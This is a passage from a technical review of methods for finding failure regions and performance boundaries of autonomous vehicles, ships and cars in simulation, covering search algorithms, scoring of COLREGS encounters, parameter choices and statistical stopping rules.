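| RAPT's NNDV | Labels or numerical scores | 2 to 18 | Batches of up to 10,000 | Loses its advantage as the noise grows |

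The classifier search is probably the best choice for a few hundred slow simulations with a handful of parameters and an outcome that jumps in a repeatable way, as long as the starting runs are spread widely enough. Evolving pairs makes more sense when a scenario is a structured object, such as a road, that is easier to alter than to describe with a few independent numbers. It can produce tight pairs with many parameters because it doesn't try to cover the space, but it therefore gives little indication of how much boundary remains to be found. NNDV is much better suited to very large numbers of runs and to missions with several performance modes.

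When chance affects a run's outcome, a wrong label near the edge can distort a classifier's boundary. In sphere packing, a run that passes by chance creates a large sphere that keeps later runs away from a real failure.

These recommendations rest mostly on how the methods work, because few studies have compared methods from different families. Betti and colleagues ran classifier and Gaussian-process searches on the same simulators. GenBo and the simple evolutionary search were also run on the same drivers, and Ge and colleagues ran all their methods on one cut-in task. The support for DeepJanus is weaker, because Riccio and Tonella compared it only with DLFuzz, and only on images of handwritten digits. DLFuzz alters single images, so it can't test a moving car. The DeepJanus driving results show a difference between two networks, but not that DeepJanus maps a boundary better than another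 search.

No published test seems to compare any of these searches with RAPT's algorithms on the same system. Batsch and colleagues cite APL's work and adapt its idea of a performance boundary to cars, but don't run its search. Debroux (2018), in *Use of Modal Analysis and Surrogate Solution Surfaces*, a US Army Research Laboratory technical note, also cites APL. Debroux proposes finding changes of mode from steep slopes in a surrogate model, much as RAPT's Gaussian-process formula does. On an artificial function with two inputs, the surrogate needed 1,099 evaluations, compared with 40,401 for a full grid. This reduction is weak evidence of the method's merit, since a much coarser grid might have shown the same modes. Debroux also didn't test an autonomous system. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Performance Boundary Identification of Highly Automated Vehicles*, likewise follow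 the slope of a surrogate model towards the boundary.

Newer work still focuses on cars. *ScenePilot* (2026) generates difficult interactions with other traffic near the boundary of what a driving policy can handle. Adaptive stress testing is a more established method for aircraft and ships. It searches for failures but doesn't map the boundary around them. *Map-Agnostic And Interactive Safety-Critical Scenario Generation via Multi-Objective Tree Search* (2026) describes the method's use on air collision avoidance, maritime systems and planners built on large language models.

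## How does the choice of parameters and scores limit what can be found?

In every search described so far, the tester first decides what to vary and how to score the result. If the tester never varies the current, no number of runs will show where a stronger current makes the vehicle turn back. A vehicle that stops moving will look safe if the tester scores only collisions.

### Ranges and units

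RAPT rescales every parameter to run from 0 to 1, so the range a tester picks also sets the unit of distance. In APL's 18-parameter underwater mission, the start time could vary by 12 hours and the position of a small obstacle by 3 kilometres. Suppose a run has two possible partners across a boundary, one that starts 30 minutes later and one with the obstacle 150 metres further east.

| Range of start times | Distance to the later start | Distance to the moved obstacle | Nearer partner |
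|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 0.042 | 0.050 | Later start |
| 6 hours | 0.083 | 0.050 | Moved obstacle |

Halving the range of start times changes which pair RAPT reports, even though the vehicle's behaviour does not change. Sensitivity scaling, which stretches the axes of influential parameters, partly corrects this but leaves the units very uneven. By Mullins's figures, a distance of 0.01 could mean moving a barrier by 152 metres, moving a small obstacle three times as far, or shifting the transmission time by 13 minutes.

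A parameter can also be a poor proxy for the condition that affects the mission. Start time affects this mission mainly through the tide. The simulated current peaks towards the north-east at 2 a.m. and towards the south-west at noon. If it changes smoothly, the current at midnight is about the same as at 4 a.m., but RAPT treats those two start times as a third of the axis apart. Using the current itself as the parameter would place them close together, though the runs would still differ in whether the current was strengthening or weakening.

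### From 18 parameters to 13

APL revised the mission before its live tests at Keyport. It dropped six parameters and added one.

| Change | Reason | What it could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Removed three small obstacles | They seldom changed the vehicle's behaviour | Rare cases where a small obstacle closes the gap beside a barrier |
| Added the starting battery level | The sensitivity analysis prompted it | Weaker effects, if the search concentrates on battery level |
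| Turned the barriers from obstacles into no-go areas | Nobody could put large obstacles in the water, and the vehicle had no sonar | Faults in real sonar, and damage from a collision |
| Made the operating area smaller | Each live run had to take less than 30 minutes | Decisions that arise only on long journeys |

The evidence for removing the small obstacles came from the old mission, in an area three kilometres square. An obstacle placed at random there is usually far from the vehicle's path, so its low average effect is weak evidence of how much an obstacle on the path would matter. APL then shrank the area. If it halved the sides, the path would also be about half as long, and each obstacle would be about twice as likely to be close to the path.

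Sensitivity to a parameter can change a lot between missions. The order of the mission areas had a strong effect in the first study, but Mullins lists it among the weak parameters in the second. A tester who uses an old sensitivity ranking to choose which parameters to drop from a new mission may drop the wrong ones.

In the first study, the vehicle most often stayed safe but failed its mission. In the revised study, 93 per cent of runs completed the mission objectives and 57 per cent broke a safety rule. Mullins attributes the easier mission to the smaller area, where the current and the obstacles put less stress on the vehicle.

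The new barriers probably helped as well. In the first study, hitting a barrier ended the run, but in the second the vehicle could cross one, fail on safety and still finish its mission. At least half of all the runs completed the mission but broke a safety rule. Under the old rules, any of those that crossed a barrier before finishing would have been total failures. The barriers were changed for practical reasons, but the change moved runs from one performance mode to another and so shifted the boundaries between modes.

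Adding the battery level produced a clear finding that the first study couldn't have produced. A vehicle that started with more than 16 per cent charge nearly always completed the mission, unless the transmission window closed before it could get there.

### Scenarios that testers throw away

APL's first study lost more than a tenth of its runs to invalid scenarios. The second lost 27,000 of its 150,000 runs. Some had scenarios that made no sense, such as a no-go area on top of a waypoint, and others failed on the computing cluster.

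Mullins drew a heat map of the no-go positions most likely to cause collisions, and most were near the waypoints or on the path between them. Positions on the waypoints themselves appear low-risk only because APL had ruled those scenarios out. A reader who didn't know this might conclude that those positions were safe.

Tengesdal and Johansen, in *Simulation Framework and Software Environment for Evaluating Automatic Ship Collision Avoidance Algorithms*, check for invalid scenarios earlier. Their generator redraws the ships' starting positions and routes until no ship starts on top of another or runs aground. This saves simulation time, although they note that redrawing can be slow.

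Testers also need to be careful about which runs they call invalid. A run may fail on the cluster because of a computing fault or because the autonomy software crashed. *Synthetic vs. Real*, by Song, Bensoussan and Mousavi, describes a driving study that left out collisions no driver could have avoided, and notes that such cases can still be relevant. They are relevant to a boundary map because the edge between avoidable and unavoidable collisions shows how much room the vehicle needs.

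### Scoring an encounter between two ships

Scoring surface vessels is harder because experts disagree about what counts as good performance. Ships must follow the international collision regulations (COLREGS). When two ships cross, the ship that has the other on its starboard side must give way, and the second ship must *stand on*, meaning hold its course and speed. When they meet head-on, both must turn to starboard.

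In *Improving Evaluation Methodology for Autonomous Surface Vessel COLREGS Compliance*, Stankiewicz and Mullins (2019) used adaptive sampling and clustering to search a testing space with many parameters for a surface vessel's failure modes and performance boundaries. The vessel had to balance the COLREGS, the rules for preventing collisions at sea, against other priorities. They concluded that conventional tests do not fully evaluate what the vessel might do.

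The AMC Test, which Bonser proposes for autonomous navigation systems, is a recent example of a conventional test. Its 80 simulator scenarios cover open sea, restricted visibility, coastal waters and complex navigation. Describing an encounter between two ships takes at least five numbers: two speeds, a distance, a bearing and a course. Even if all 80 scenarios were two-ship encounters, they could cover every combination of only about 2.4 values per number. So the claim of incompleteness is right, but it holds for any finite set of tests.

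Tengesdal and Johansen point out that the other vessels generated in APL's own study all held a constant velocity, which doesn't always reflect what ships do in a dangerous encounter. A vessel on a fixed course can represent a ship that ignores its duty to give way, but not one that turns late or turns the wrong way just as the autonomous vessel reacts, so the search could not have found failures that depend on such a turn.

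The scoring rules can also create boundaries that have nothing to do with the vessel. COLREGS don't specify how close to dead ahead another ship must be for the encounter to count as head-on. According to *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation* (2026), some studies have used 5 degrees either side and others 15. Suppose a ship approaches from 10 degrees to port. Under the 15-degree limit, the encounter is head-on and the autonomous vessel should turn to starboard. Under the 5-degree limit, it is a crossing and the vessel should hold its course, so the same turn would be a violation.

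### Scoring encounters between several ships

With three or more ships, the COLREGS rules can contradict each other. *Assessing Scene Generation Techniques for Testing COLREGS-Compliance of Autonomous Surface Vehicles* (Frey, Kargén and Varró, 2025) calls a scenario ambiguous if a vessel must give way to one ship and stand on (hold its course and speed) for another. *Quantifying Good Seamanship For Autonomous Surface Vessel Performance Evaluation* (Stankiewicz, Heistand and Kobilarov) studies a case in which three ships head for the same point at 20 knots, on courses 120 degrees apart. Each should give way to the ship on its starboard side and stand on for the one on its port side. No ship can do both, so a score that checks each rule separately will penalise every ship whatever it does.

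They propose scoring *good seamanship* instead, which means keeping the risk of collision low and acting early. The calculation goes as follows.

1. Draw an ellipse around each ship, extending furthest ahead and to starboard, that other ships should stay out of.
2. Find the factor *f* by which the ellipse must be scaled to put the other ship on its edge. The risk is 1/(1 + *e*^(10(*f* − 0.5))), which is under 1 per cent at the edge of the ellipse and 50 per cent halfway in.
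3. Combine the risks from both ships' ellipses, and take the highest value over the coming minutes, assuming that both ships hold their course and speed.
4. Multiply by an *action index*, which uses the same formula with a larger ellipse and rises as the vessel delays its manoeuvre.
5. Combine the results for all the other ships into one risk curve.

The final score depends on the curve's peak and on how long the risk stays high:

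*S* = *J*ₘ(1 + 0.75(2*J*c − 1)(1 − *J*ₘ))

*J*ₘ is 1 minus the peak risk, and *J*c is close to 1 if the peak is brief.

| How the ships steer | *J*ₘ | *J*c | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each turns 30 degrees to starboard early on | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| A planner applies COLREGS to each other ship separately | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| The same planner, averaged over 100 varied encounters | 0.52 | 0.94 | 0.69 |

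The ranking makes sense because the planner couldn't reconcile its two duties, so it delayed its turn and kept changing course and speed. All three ships here run the same kind of software with different settings, so they also react, which partly answers the criticism about constant velocity.

The risk values themselves are much less reliable, because they depend on the size of the larger ellipse. Stankiewicz and colleagues say they set this arbitrarily, at one nautical mile ahead and to starboard and half that on the other sides. If another ship is halfway into the ellipse, on a course that makes a collision certain under the formula, the overall risk is 0.50. Making the ellipse 50 per cent larger raises the risk to 0.84, even though neither ship's position or course has changed. A boundary drawn at a fixed pass mark would therefore move as well.

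Stankiewicz later built this measure of risk into a path planner. He searched for the planner's failures in three testing spaces, two with one other vessel and one with several, using separate scores for the mission, safety and COLREGS. The search found several types of failure that he hadn't expected. Keeping the scores separate is wise, because a planner that minimises a formula will tend to score well on it even where the formula is wrong.

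### Newer ways to score a manoeuvre

*An approach to establishing evaluation criteria for unmanned surface vessel manoeuvres* combines 12 measures into a weighted average between 0 and 1. The closest distance to the other ship has three times the weight of most other measures. In one simulated crossing, the vessel passed 1.89 nautical miles from the other ship after several hesitant changes of course and speed, and scored 0.74. In another, it made a single clear turn, passed at 1.97 nautical miles and scored 0.99.

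The overall score also drops to zero if the distance measure reaches zero. If everything else is perfect, the score falls gradually to 0.8 as the ships pass closer together, then jumps to 0. An adaptive search would find that jump and concentrate its runs there, although the ships' paths may hardly differ from one side of it to the other. The method has no pass mark yet, so it can compare two versions of the software but can't determine whether either is good enough.

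Setting a pass mark is difficult because experts disagree. Johns Hopkins APL interviewed specialists while developing a scoring tool for the US Navy's uncrewed vessels and found that some captains expected a turn of 25 degrees where others wanted 30. APL began comparing the tool's scores with grades from Navy ship-handling instructors. Early results showed some correlation, but also disagreements that led APL to rework parts of the algorithm.

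An alternative is to keep the scores separate. *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (2026) derives three measures for each of the other ships, covering collision severity, giving way and standing on. An example from Tengesdal and Johansen shows why this is useful. In an encounter with three other ships, their vessel scored 0.25 for a crossing where it gave way late, 0 for a head-on meeting where it failed to give way properly, and 0.95 for a crossing where it stood on. Its safety score was the maximum 1.0 against all three ships, although Tengesdal and Johansen describe the last crossing as close to a collision. The safety score alone would not have led a search back to this encounter.

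### Ships that react, and whole trajectories

Ships that react to each other make encounters more realistic, but testers have to decide how those ships behave. *Intelligent Sailing Model for Open Sea Navigation* (Krasowski, Schärdinger and colleagues, 2025) simulates vessels that follow the traffic rules while heading for their own waypoints, and tests 4,049 critical scenarios. Some of these include recorded ship movements or paths designed by hand to be dangerous. This mixture matters because if every other ship obeys the rules, the search can't test what happens when one doesn't. Tengesdal and Johansen let the tester choose whether each ship avoids collisions, follows a fixed plan or repeats a recorded track.

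Physical tests can also include reacting ships. Woerner (2016), in *Multi-contact protocol-constrained collision avoidance for autonomous marine vehicles*, had up to five autonomous vessels interact on the water. The tests produced over 6,150 encounters between pairs of vessels from only 10 scenarios, so they covered a few situations thoroughly.

A search can also vary another ship's whole route, instead of giving it a fixed velocity from the start as APL's surface study did. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to choose waypoints for several ships during the run, aiming to cause a collision. The reward rises when a ship sets up an interception and falls when it changes course abruptly. This penalty keeps the ships' behavior believable, but it also makes the search less likely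 to try a sudden swerve, which a real ship might make if its steering failed.

The trained search still worked on another version of the collision-avoidance system, so a developer may not have to start again after every software update.

### A failure that looked like a safe run

A precise score can still miss a whole type of failure. In *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function*, Awasthi, Imran and colleagues (2025) tested a planner that steers a car past a slower vehicle on a two-lane road. They used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a Gaussian process to the finished runs and uses it to look for the scenario with the highest score.

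The planner treats avoiding a collision as an absolute constraint, and no run ended in a collision. A tester who scored only collisions would have found nothing wrong, even though the car could leave the road while overtaking, or the planner's solver could fail to find any valid plan at the start.

Awasthi and colleagues first ran a full grid of scenarios and clustered the results, so they knew how common each failure was.

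| Parameters varied | Grid runs | Road departures | Solver failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both vehicles' speeds and the gap between them | 1,331 | 56 (4%) | 52 (4%) |
| The same, plus the car's position in its lane, wind and road friction | 19,800 | 6,174 (31%) | 720 (4%) |

The choice of ranges explains much of the jump in road departures. The new scenarios included winds of up to 25 metres per second and roads as slippery as ice, and the planner wasn't designed to account for either.

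The main score was the car's greatest sideways distance from the centreline, and 3.5 metres counted as failure. If the solver failed at the start, the car never moved and the score stayed at its starting value of 1.75 metres, so the search treated a complete failure the same as an uneventful drive.

With six parameters, the search on this score found road departures quickly, but 31 per cent of the grid runs ended that way, so its 30 starting runs would almost certainly include one. It found solver failures much less reliably, and one of the ten searches needed 472 runs to find its first. Choosing scenarios at random from the grid would take about 28 runs on average to find a solver failure. A grid has many points at the edges of the ranges, so random choice over the whole space might take a few times longer, but needing 472 runs would still be very unlucky.

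Awasthi and colleagues fixed the problem by alternating between two scores, the sideways distance and whether the solver had failed. This reduced the average number of runs needed to find a solver failure and the variation between searches. The fix requires knowing about solver failures beforehand, and they knew about them from the full grid.

Which failure types a search found also depended on its acquisition function, the rule for choosing the next scenario to run. The three-parameter experiments tested two of these functions with each score, running ten searches per combination and stopping each search at 150 runs. Probability of improvement, which favours scenarios likely to beat the highest score so far, missed one of the two failure types in five of the ten searches on sideways distance and in two of the ten on solver status. Thompson sampling, which draws a random function from the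 model and runs the scenario where that function is highest, found both types in every search.

Awasthi and colleagues report that their method was up to two orders of magnitude more efficient than the grid. They got this figure by comparing finding one example of each failure with running all 19,800 scenarios, which also shows how far each failure region extends. They didn't compare the method with random sampling, so the study is much better evidence about the choice of scores than about the speed of the search.

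### How much should a tester include?

More parameters and scores can reveal more kinds of failure, but they also spread the runs more thinly. Describing another ship's start takes about four numbers, so three ships add 12 parameters. Giving each ship three waypoints adds 18 more. That makes 30 parameters, compared with 18 in RAPT's largest published study, and it doesn't include the weather or the vessel's own mission. Scoring collision, giving way and standing on for each ship produces nine scores.

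Starting broad and then narrowing the search, as APL did, is sensible if the tester checks what the narrowing removed. For example, APL could have rerun the boundary pairs from its 13-parameter search with the small obstacles put back at random positions. If the outcomes had rarely changed, APL would have had good reason to leave the obstacles out. Scores are easier to add than parameters, because even a score that didn't guide the search can reveal a failure afterwards, provided that the search happened to run a scenario where the failure occurs.

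### Are generated scenarios realistic?

Testers can also use data to define the testing space. Tengesdal and Johansen describe a method that uses ship-tracking records to estimate how often different distances, speeds and bearings occur, then generates new encounters from those estimates. This keeps the search close to real traffic, but near misses are rare in ordinary records, so the records contain little data about the encounters that matter most.

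Song and colleagues measured how much generated scenarios can differ from real ones. They compared 1,049 simulated collisions from DeepScenario, a public collection produced partly by reinforcement learning, with 282 real collisions that companies testing autonomous cars reported in California.

| Feature | Real collisions | Simulated collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 5% | 49% |
| Dark, with street lights | 33% | 50% |
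| Rear-end collision | 63% | 41% |
| Collision with a pedestrian | 0.4% | 10% |
| Unusual road conditions, such as roadworks | 3% | None |

The comparison can't show that DeepScenario has too much rain, because nobody outside the companies knows how often they tested in the rain. For a boundary map, the proportions matter less than which conditions are missing. Extra runs in the rain waste some computing time but don't hide a boundary. DeepScenario had no snow, fog, roadworks or cyclists, so it couldn't contain any failure that depends on them.

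Some of these gaps came from the simulator. DeepScenario's lead author told Song and colleagues that the simulator couldn't produce snow or several unusual road conditions, and that cars sometimes flew into the air after a collision. Song and colleagues recommend using several simulators with different capabilities. Testers could then vary more conditions, and if a scenario ended differently in two simulators, they would know that at least one had simulated it wrongly.

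## When can testers say that every failure region has been found?

A tester with good parameters and scores can still miss a failure region because no run has entered it. No finite number of runs can rule out every such region, but random runs can put a likely upper limit on the size of a missed one. Testers also stop for other reasons, such as low estimated uncertainty in a surrogate model or many runs in a row without new failures. Each of these reasons depends on an assumption that may not hold for autonomous vehicles.

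### What random runs can rule out

A region's *volume*, *v*, is the share of the testing space that it takes up. One random run misses it with probability 1 − *v*, so *n* independent random runs all miss it with probability

(1 − *v*)^*n*

The chance of missing a failure region that takes up a fraction *v* of the space falls to 5 per cent after about 3/*v* independent, uniformly random runs. If a region takes up a thousandth of the space, a tester needs about 3,000 such runs for a 95 per cent chance of entering it.

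With many parameters, even a wide region can have a tiny volume.

| Parameters that define the region | Share of each axis it spans | Volume | Random runs for a 95% chance of entering it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 0.001 | 3,000 |
| 6 | 30% | 0.0007 | 4,100 |
| 18 | 50% | 0.000004 | 785,000 |
| 18 | 30% | 0.0000000004 | 7.7 billion |

APL's 18-parameter study had 850,000 valid Sobol runs. If the runs had been random, there would have been a 96 per cent chance that at least one entered a region spanning half of every axis, but only about a 1 in 3,000 chance for a region spanning 30 per cent of every axis. If only six of the 18 parameters decide whether the vehicle fails, the region spans the other 12 axes completely, and a few thousand runs will probably find it (see the six-parameter row).

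The formula depends on a region's volume, not its shape. A grid of 1,000 runs spaced 0.1 apart in three dimensions could miss a flat slab of failures 0.05 thick that crosses the whole space, while 1,000 random runs would almost certainly hit it. The grid does better on compact regions, because every cube more than 0.1 wide contains at least one of its runs.

The 3/*v* rule applies to a single region. If there are ten, each with a volume of 0.001, 3,000 runs have only about a 60 per cent chance of entering all of them. At most 1/*v* separate regions of volume *v* can fit in the space, so ln(20/*v*)/*v* runs give at least a 95 per cent chance of entering every one, however many there are. For a volume of 0.001, that is about 9,900 runs.

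One failed run may not be enough to identify a failure region. In APL's underwater study, for example, RAPT's clustering had a 20-run minimum. A tester needs about 28,000 random runs for a 95 per cent chance of getting at least 20 in a region of volume 0.001. Testers also need more runs when outcomes depend on chance. If the vehicle fails in only half the runs inside the region, the same chance of seeing at least one failure takes about 6,000 runs instead of 3,000.

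If none of *n* random runs has failed, the same formula puts the total volume of the failure regions below 3/*n* with 95 per cent confidence. Corso and colleagues give a different limit for this case, based on Hoeffding's inequality, which would require about 1.8 million runs to show that the failure probability is below 0.001. Hoeffding's inequality applies to averages in general and is very loose when failures are rare. The exact formula needs only 3,000 runs, so a tester who has seen no failures should use it instead.

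### Why a boundary search can miss an island

An adaptive search does few runs in areas where all the outcomes so far are the same, so it can miss an island of failures inside a safe area. NNDV gives a candidate a score of zero if all its nearest runs succeeded, however far away they are. The search therefore finds such an island only when a run lands in it by chance. After that, neighbouring runs have different outcomes, and the search maps the island quickly.

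Some of that chance comes from the first batch, which is random. APL's million-run search used batches of 10,000, enough for a 95 per cent chance that at least one random run lands in a region of volume 0.0003. In later batches, the search explores uniform areas only if it runs out of candidates rated above zero. Suppose a fifth of all candidates have neighbours that disagree, and so are rated above zero. If the search draws two candidates for every one it runs, it has to fill 60 per cent of the batch with zero-rated candidates. If it draws ten for every one, it can fill the whole batch from around known boundaries. Mullins leaves this ratio to the user, and a higher ratio can reduce the chance of finding islands.

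The danger is smaller in the 18-parameter mission, because runs there are so far apart that neighbouring runs often have different outcomes anyway. It is greatest when there are few parameters and outcomes are repeatable, the same conditions in which NNDV did best.

RAPT's Gaussian-process formula has the same weakness. In the earlier example, the vehicle succeeded with the obstacle at 0.40 (score 1) and failed at 0.60 (score 0). Suppose it had succeeded at both. The straddle rule with a threshold of 0.5 is a useful comparison.

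| Outcomes at 0.40 and 0.60 | σ at 0.50 | RAPT's slope formula at 0.50 | Straddle at 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, failure | 0.59 | 4.2 | 1.13 |
| Success, success | 0.59 | 0 | 0.59 |

The model is equally uncertain about the midpoint between two successes and the midpoint between two runs with different outcomes. Between two successes, the predicted curve is flat at the midpoint, so RAPT's rating is zero there, and it stays below 0.3 everywhere between the two runs. With straddle, a large σ can make up for a prediction far from the threshold. Straddle still rates the midpoint between different outcomes higher, but it would eventually select the midpoint between the two successes too.

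### Reserving runs for exploration

The simplest protection against missing a failure region is to reserve some runs for scenarios chosen at random, without regard to earlier results. With 10,000 runs, a tester could make 2,000 random and use the other 8,000 for the boundary search. The random runs would have a 95 per cent chance of entering any one region that fills 0.15 per cent of the scenario space. If all 10,000 runs were random, they would have the same chance of entering a region that fills only 0.03 per cent, but the known boundaries would be much less precise.

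A tester can also use NNDV to explore by setting the exponent on disagreement to zero for some batches, so that only distance counts. Raising the exponent on distance wouldn't help, because the score would still be zero wherever the disagreement is zero. Batches chosen by distance are good at filling gaps, but the formula for missed regions applies only to independent random runs, so a tester who wants to quote a confidence level needs some of those as well.

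### When the surrogate model is confident

Many searches, including those that use the U rule or LSE, stop when the surrogate model's predictions have high confidence. This assumes that the tester has chosen the right kernel. A survey, *Active learning for structural reliability* (2021), describes stopping rules based on the acquisition function as extremely conservative, because they add unnecessary runs. However, they are conservative only about scenarios where the predictions have low confidence, so a search can still stop before it finds an isolated failure region that the model has labeled safe with high confidence.

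Yeh (2026), in *Inner optimizers in active-learning Kriging reliability analysis*, used systems with several separate failure regions of known probability to test how often this happens. A Gaussian-process search estimated the total failure probability and stopped when the model's estimate of its own error was 2 per cent or less in two consecutive rounds. Yeh counted a region as learned if the search estimated its probability to within a factor of two.

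One method, which chooses runs by climbing towards the best acquisition value from several starting points, left at least one failure region unlearned in 59 of 60 searches. Across all the methods, 198 searches left a region unlearned, and all of them underestimated the total failure probability. Of these, 17 met the stopping rule. Their estimates were 38 to 89 per cent of the correct value, so the actual error was 11 to 62 per cent, compared with the model's estimated error of 2 per cent.

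The other 181 searches used up their budgets without satisfying the rule, so it rejected most of the bad maps. But 13 of the 17 bad maps it accepted came from searches that choose from a fixed pool of candidates, the method Yeh recommends by default. He also recommends checking coverage separately, whatever the method. These were smooth test problems, and autonomy software that changes plans suddenly should be harder to model, so the result is strong evidence against treating a surrogate's confidence as proof that every failure region has been found.

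*Part-X* (Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues, 2021) addresses the case where a tester has used up the testing budget without finding a failure. Each run gets a score, which is positive if the system meets its requirement and negative if it doesn't. Part-X divides the testing space into boxes and fits a separate Gaussian process to the scores in each, then estimates how low and how high the score could plausibly go in that box.

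- If even the lowest plausible score is above zero, Part-X classifies the box as safe for now.
- If even the highest is below zero, it classifies the box as failing.
- Otherwise it runs more scenarios there and may split the box.

At the end, Part-X estimates the probability that a failure exists and the volume of the failing regions. Using a separate model for each box is an improvement for autonomous vehicles, because an abrupt change in the score in one part of the space no longer distorts predictions elsewhere. Part-X assumes only that the score is locally continuous. But if a box contains a narrow pocket of failures and every run in the box succeeded, the box's model has no data from that pocket.

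### When the runs cover the space

A tester can replace the surrogate with a known limit on how fast the score changes, called a Lipschitz constant. Suppose a vehicle must stay at least 20 metres from an obstacle, and in one run its minimum distance is 60 metres. If moving the obstacle by a metre can change that minimum by at most 2 metres, the vehicle is safe for every obstacle position within 20 metres of the tested one. Enough runs would prove that the whole space is safe if the safe regions around them covered it.

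Twenty metres is 0.01 of a two-kilometre axis, and covering a three-parameter space with spheres of that radius takes at least 240,000 runs. The assumed limit on how fast the outcome can change is a bigger problem than the number of runs. In APL's example with the pentagonal obstacle, a step of 0.01 turned an early return into a collision, and no finite limit holds across such a jump. Estimating the limit from finished runs doesn't solve this, because the estimate leaves out any jump that those runs haven't crossed. The sphere-packing search of Ge and colleagues assumes that no sphere contains a jump, so it can fill the space and still miss a small failure region.

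Other measures describe only how well the runs fill the space. Corso and colleagues discuss *dispersion*, the radius of the largest ball that contains no run. Dispersion measures gaps clearly but is hard to compute with many parameters. A version that is easier to compute lays a grid over the space and averages the distance from each grid point to the nearest run, capping each distance at the grid spacing. This average can obscure a large gap. If 980 of 1,000 grid points have a run on them and the other 20 form one empty block, coverage is 98 per cent even though the block takes up about 2 per cent of the space.

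They also describe *star discrepancy*, the largest difference between a region's share of the runs and its share of the volume. It suits designs that spread runs evenly, but it penalises a boundary search for concentrating them. If half the runs are in a tenth of the space, the discrepancy is at least 0.4 and the coverage score is at most 60 per cent, even if the remaining runs leave no large gap.

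Testers can apply a stricter stopping rule to individual cells. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) divides the conditions into cells and places tests at safety-relevant edges and at combinations of two or three factors. It then adds runs until the failure rate in every tracked cell has a narrow Wilson interval, a confidence interval that works well for small samples. A cell without failures needs 35 runs to reach a half-width of 5 percentage points, and its failure rate could still be almost 10 per cent. If a tester cuts each of 18 axes in half, testing every cell 35 times takes 9.2 million runs. Tracking fewer cells makes the rule practical but leaves the others unchecked.

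In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) point out that testers of autonomous vehicles still have no settled rule for when to stop. Dividing continuous parameters into cells is arbitrary, and even with 100 per cent coverage, testers don't know the chance of a crash in a random scenario. These objections are right, but testers can still use a coverage measure to direct the next runs to the largest gap.

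### When new failures stop appearing

Testers often stop when extra runs no longer reveal anything new. Corso and colleagues describe a formal version of this rule, in which testers divide the increase in coverage by the number of runs added and stop when the result falls below a threshold. The rule is useful when part of the space is unreachable and coverage can never get close to 100 per cent.

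*WM-Cov* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more demanding rule for driving simulators that use generative models to create traffic. Coverage growth, the number of new failure modes, and the width of the uncertainty interval for the failure rate must all become small over a recent window of runs. No gaps may remain in coverage of the required conditions. Before counting anything, the method removes duplicates and failures that the simulator caused. In the main experiment, 304 of 360 requested runs produced complete evidence and 56 only partial evidence, so counting requests would have overstated the amount of testing.

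These checks make the count more reliable, but a quiet spell is still weak evidence that no small regions remain. Five hundred random runs have a 78 per cent chance of missing a region of volume 0.0005. A quiet spell in adaptive runs can be even weaker evidence, because a search that keeps refining one boundary will also stop finding new modes. According to the 2021 reliability survey, rules based on stable results can stop a search too early when the initial surrogate is very inaccurate. Requiring the quiet spell to occur among random runs would remove much of this problem.

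### Estimating what remains unseen

Ecologists face a similar question when they count the species in a forest. Marcel Böhme applied their methods to software in *STADS* (2018), which treats each kind of program behaviour as a species and each test as a sample. The main tool is the *Good–Turing estimator*. If *f*₁ is the number of kinds that appeared exactly once in *n* runs, the probability that the next run shows a new kind is about

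*f*₁/*n*

Suppose a tester does 2,000 random runs of an underwater mission and sees 12 kinds of outcome.

| How often each kind appeared | Kinds of outcome | Total runs |
|---|---|---|
| Seven times or more | 6 | 1,992 |
| Twice | 2 | 4 |
| Once | 4 | 4 |

The estimate is 4/2,000, or 0.2 per cent. Any of the 2,000 runs could equally well have come last, and four of them had outcomes seen in no other run, so about one run in 500 should show something new. Because the runs are uniform, this also estimates the total volume of the unseen kinds. With only four singletons, the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two. If every observed kind had appeared at least twice, the estimate would be zero, which would be too optimistic.

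Böhme used the estimator to decide when to stop *fuzzing*, a method that finds bugs by feeding a program huge numbers of generated inputs. In one example, the estimated chance of a discovery was 7 in a million after 12 hours and 0.8 in a million after a day. A tester can compare this estimate with an acceptable limit.

The estimator's accuracy depends on how the tester defines a kind. If the tester defines kinds by their scores, and two separate failure regions both contain collisions, the estimate won't account for the second region once the first is found. Counting regions instead solves this, but not with RAPT's 20-run minimum, because no region could then appear exactly once and the estimate would always be zero. The tester would have to count every isolated failure as a possible region.

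A run can also produce several new labels at once. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, describe an imaginary program in which 1,533 pieces of code have each run exactly once after 190 tests. The Good–Turing estimate is then 1,533/190, or 8.07, which is impossible for a probability. All 1,533 pieces appeared in just three tests, so counting tests instead gives 3/190, or about 0.02. On eight real programs, this change cut the typical error to a fifth of what it was. RAPT's underwater mission had 66 detailed scores, so a tester should likewise count the runs that contain a unique score rather than the unique scores themselves.

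### Why adaptive runs spoil the estimate

Good–Turing assumes that every run comes from the same distribution, but an adaptive search keeps changing its distribution. In the example above, the four outcomes that appeared once would differ from their neighbours, so NNDV would place more runs near them. After ten more runs around each, those outcomes would probably have appeared more than once. The estimate could then drop from 0.2 per cent to zero even though nobody had tested anywhere new.

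Fuzzing has the same problem for a slightly different reason. A *greybox* fuzzer saves inputs that reach new code and alters them to make new ones, so its chance of finding a particular bug rises during the campaign. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that estimators designed for random inputs substantially underestimate the true risk. A campaign might have to run orders of magnitude longer before the true risk falls to the estimated level.

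Researchers haven't fully worked out how to tell when every failure region has been found. Lee and Böhme compared three estimators designed for greybox fuzzing. One underestimated by at least a factor of 100 on all eight programs. Their own was the best of the three, but it still overestimated by a factor of about 30 on average. Overestimating is the safer error because it wastes runs, whereas underestimating leads testers to stop too early.

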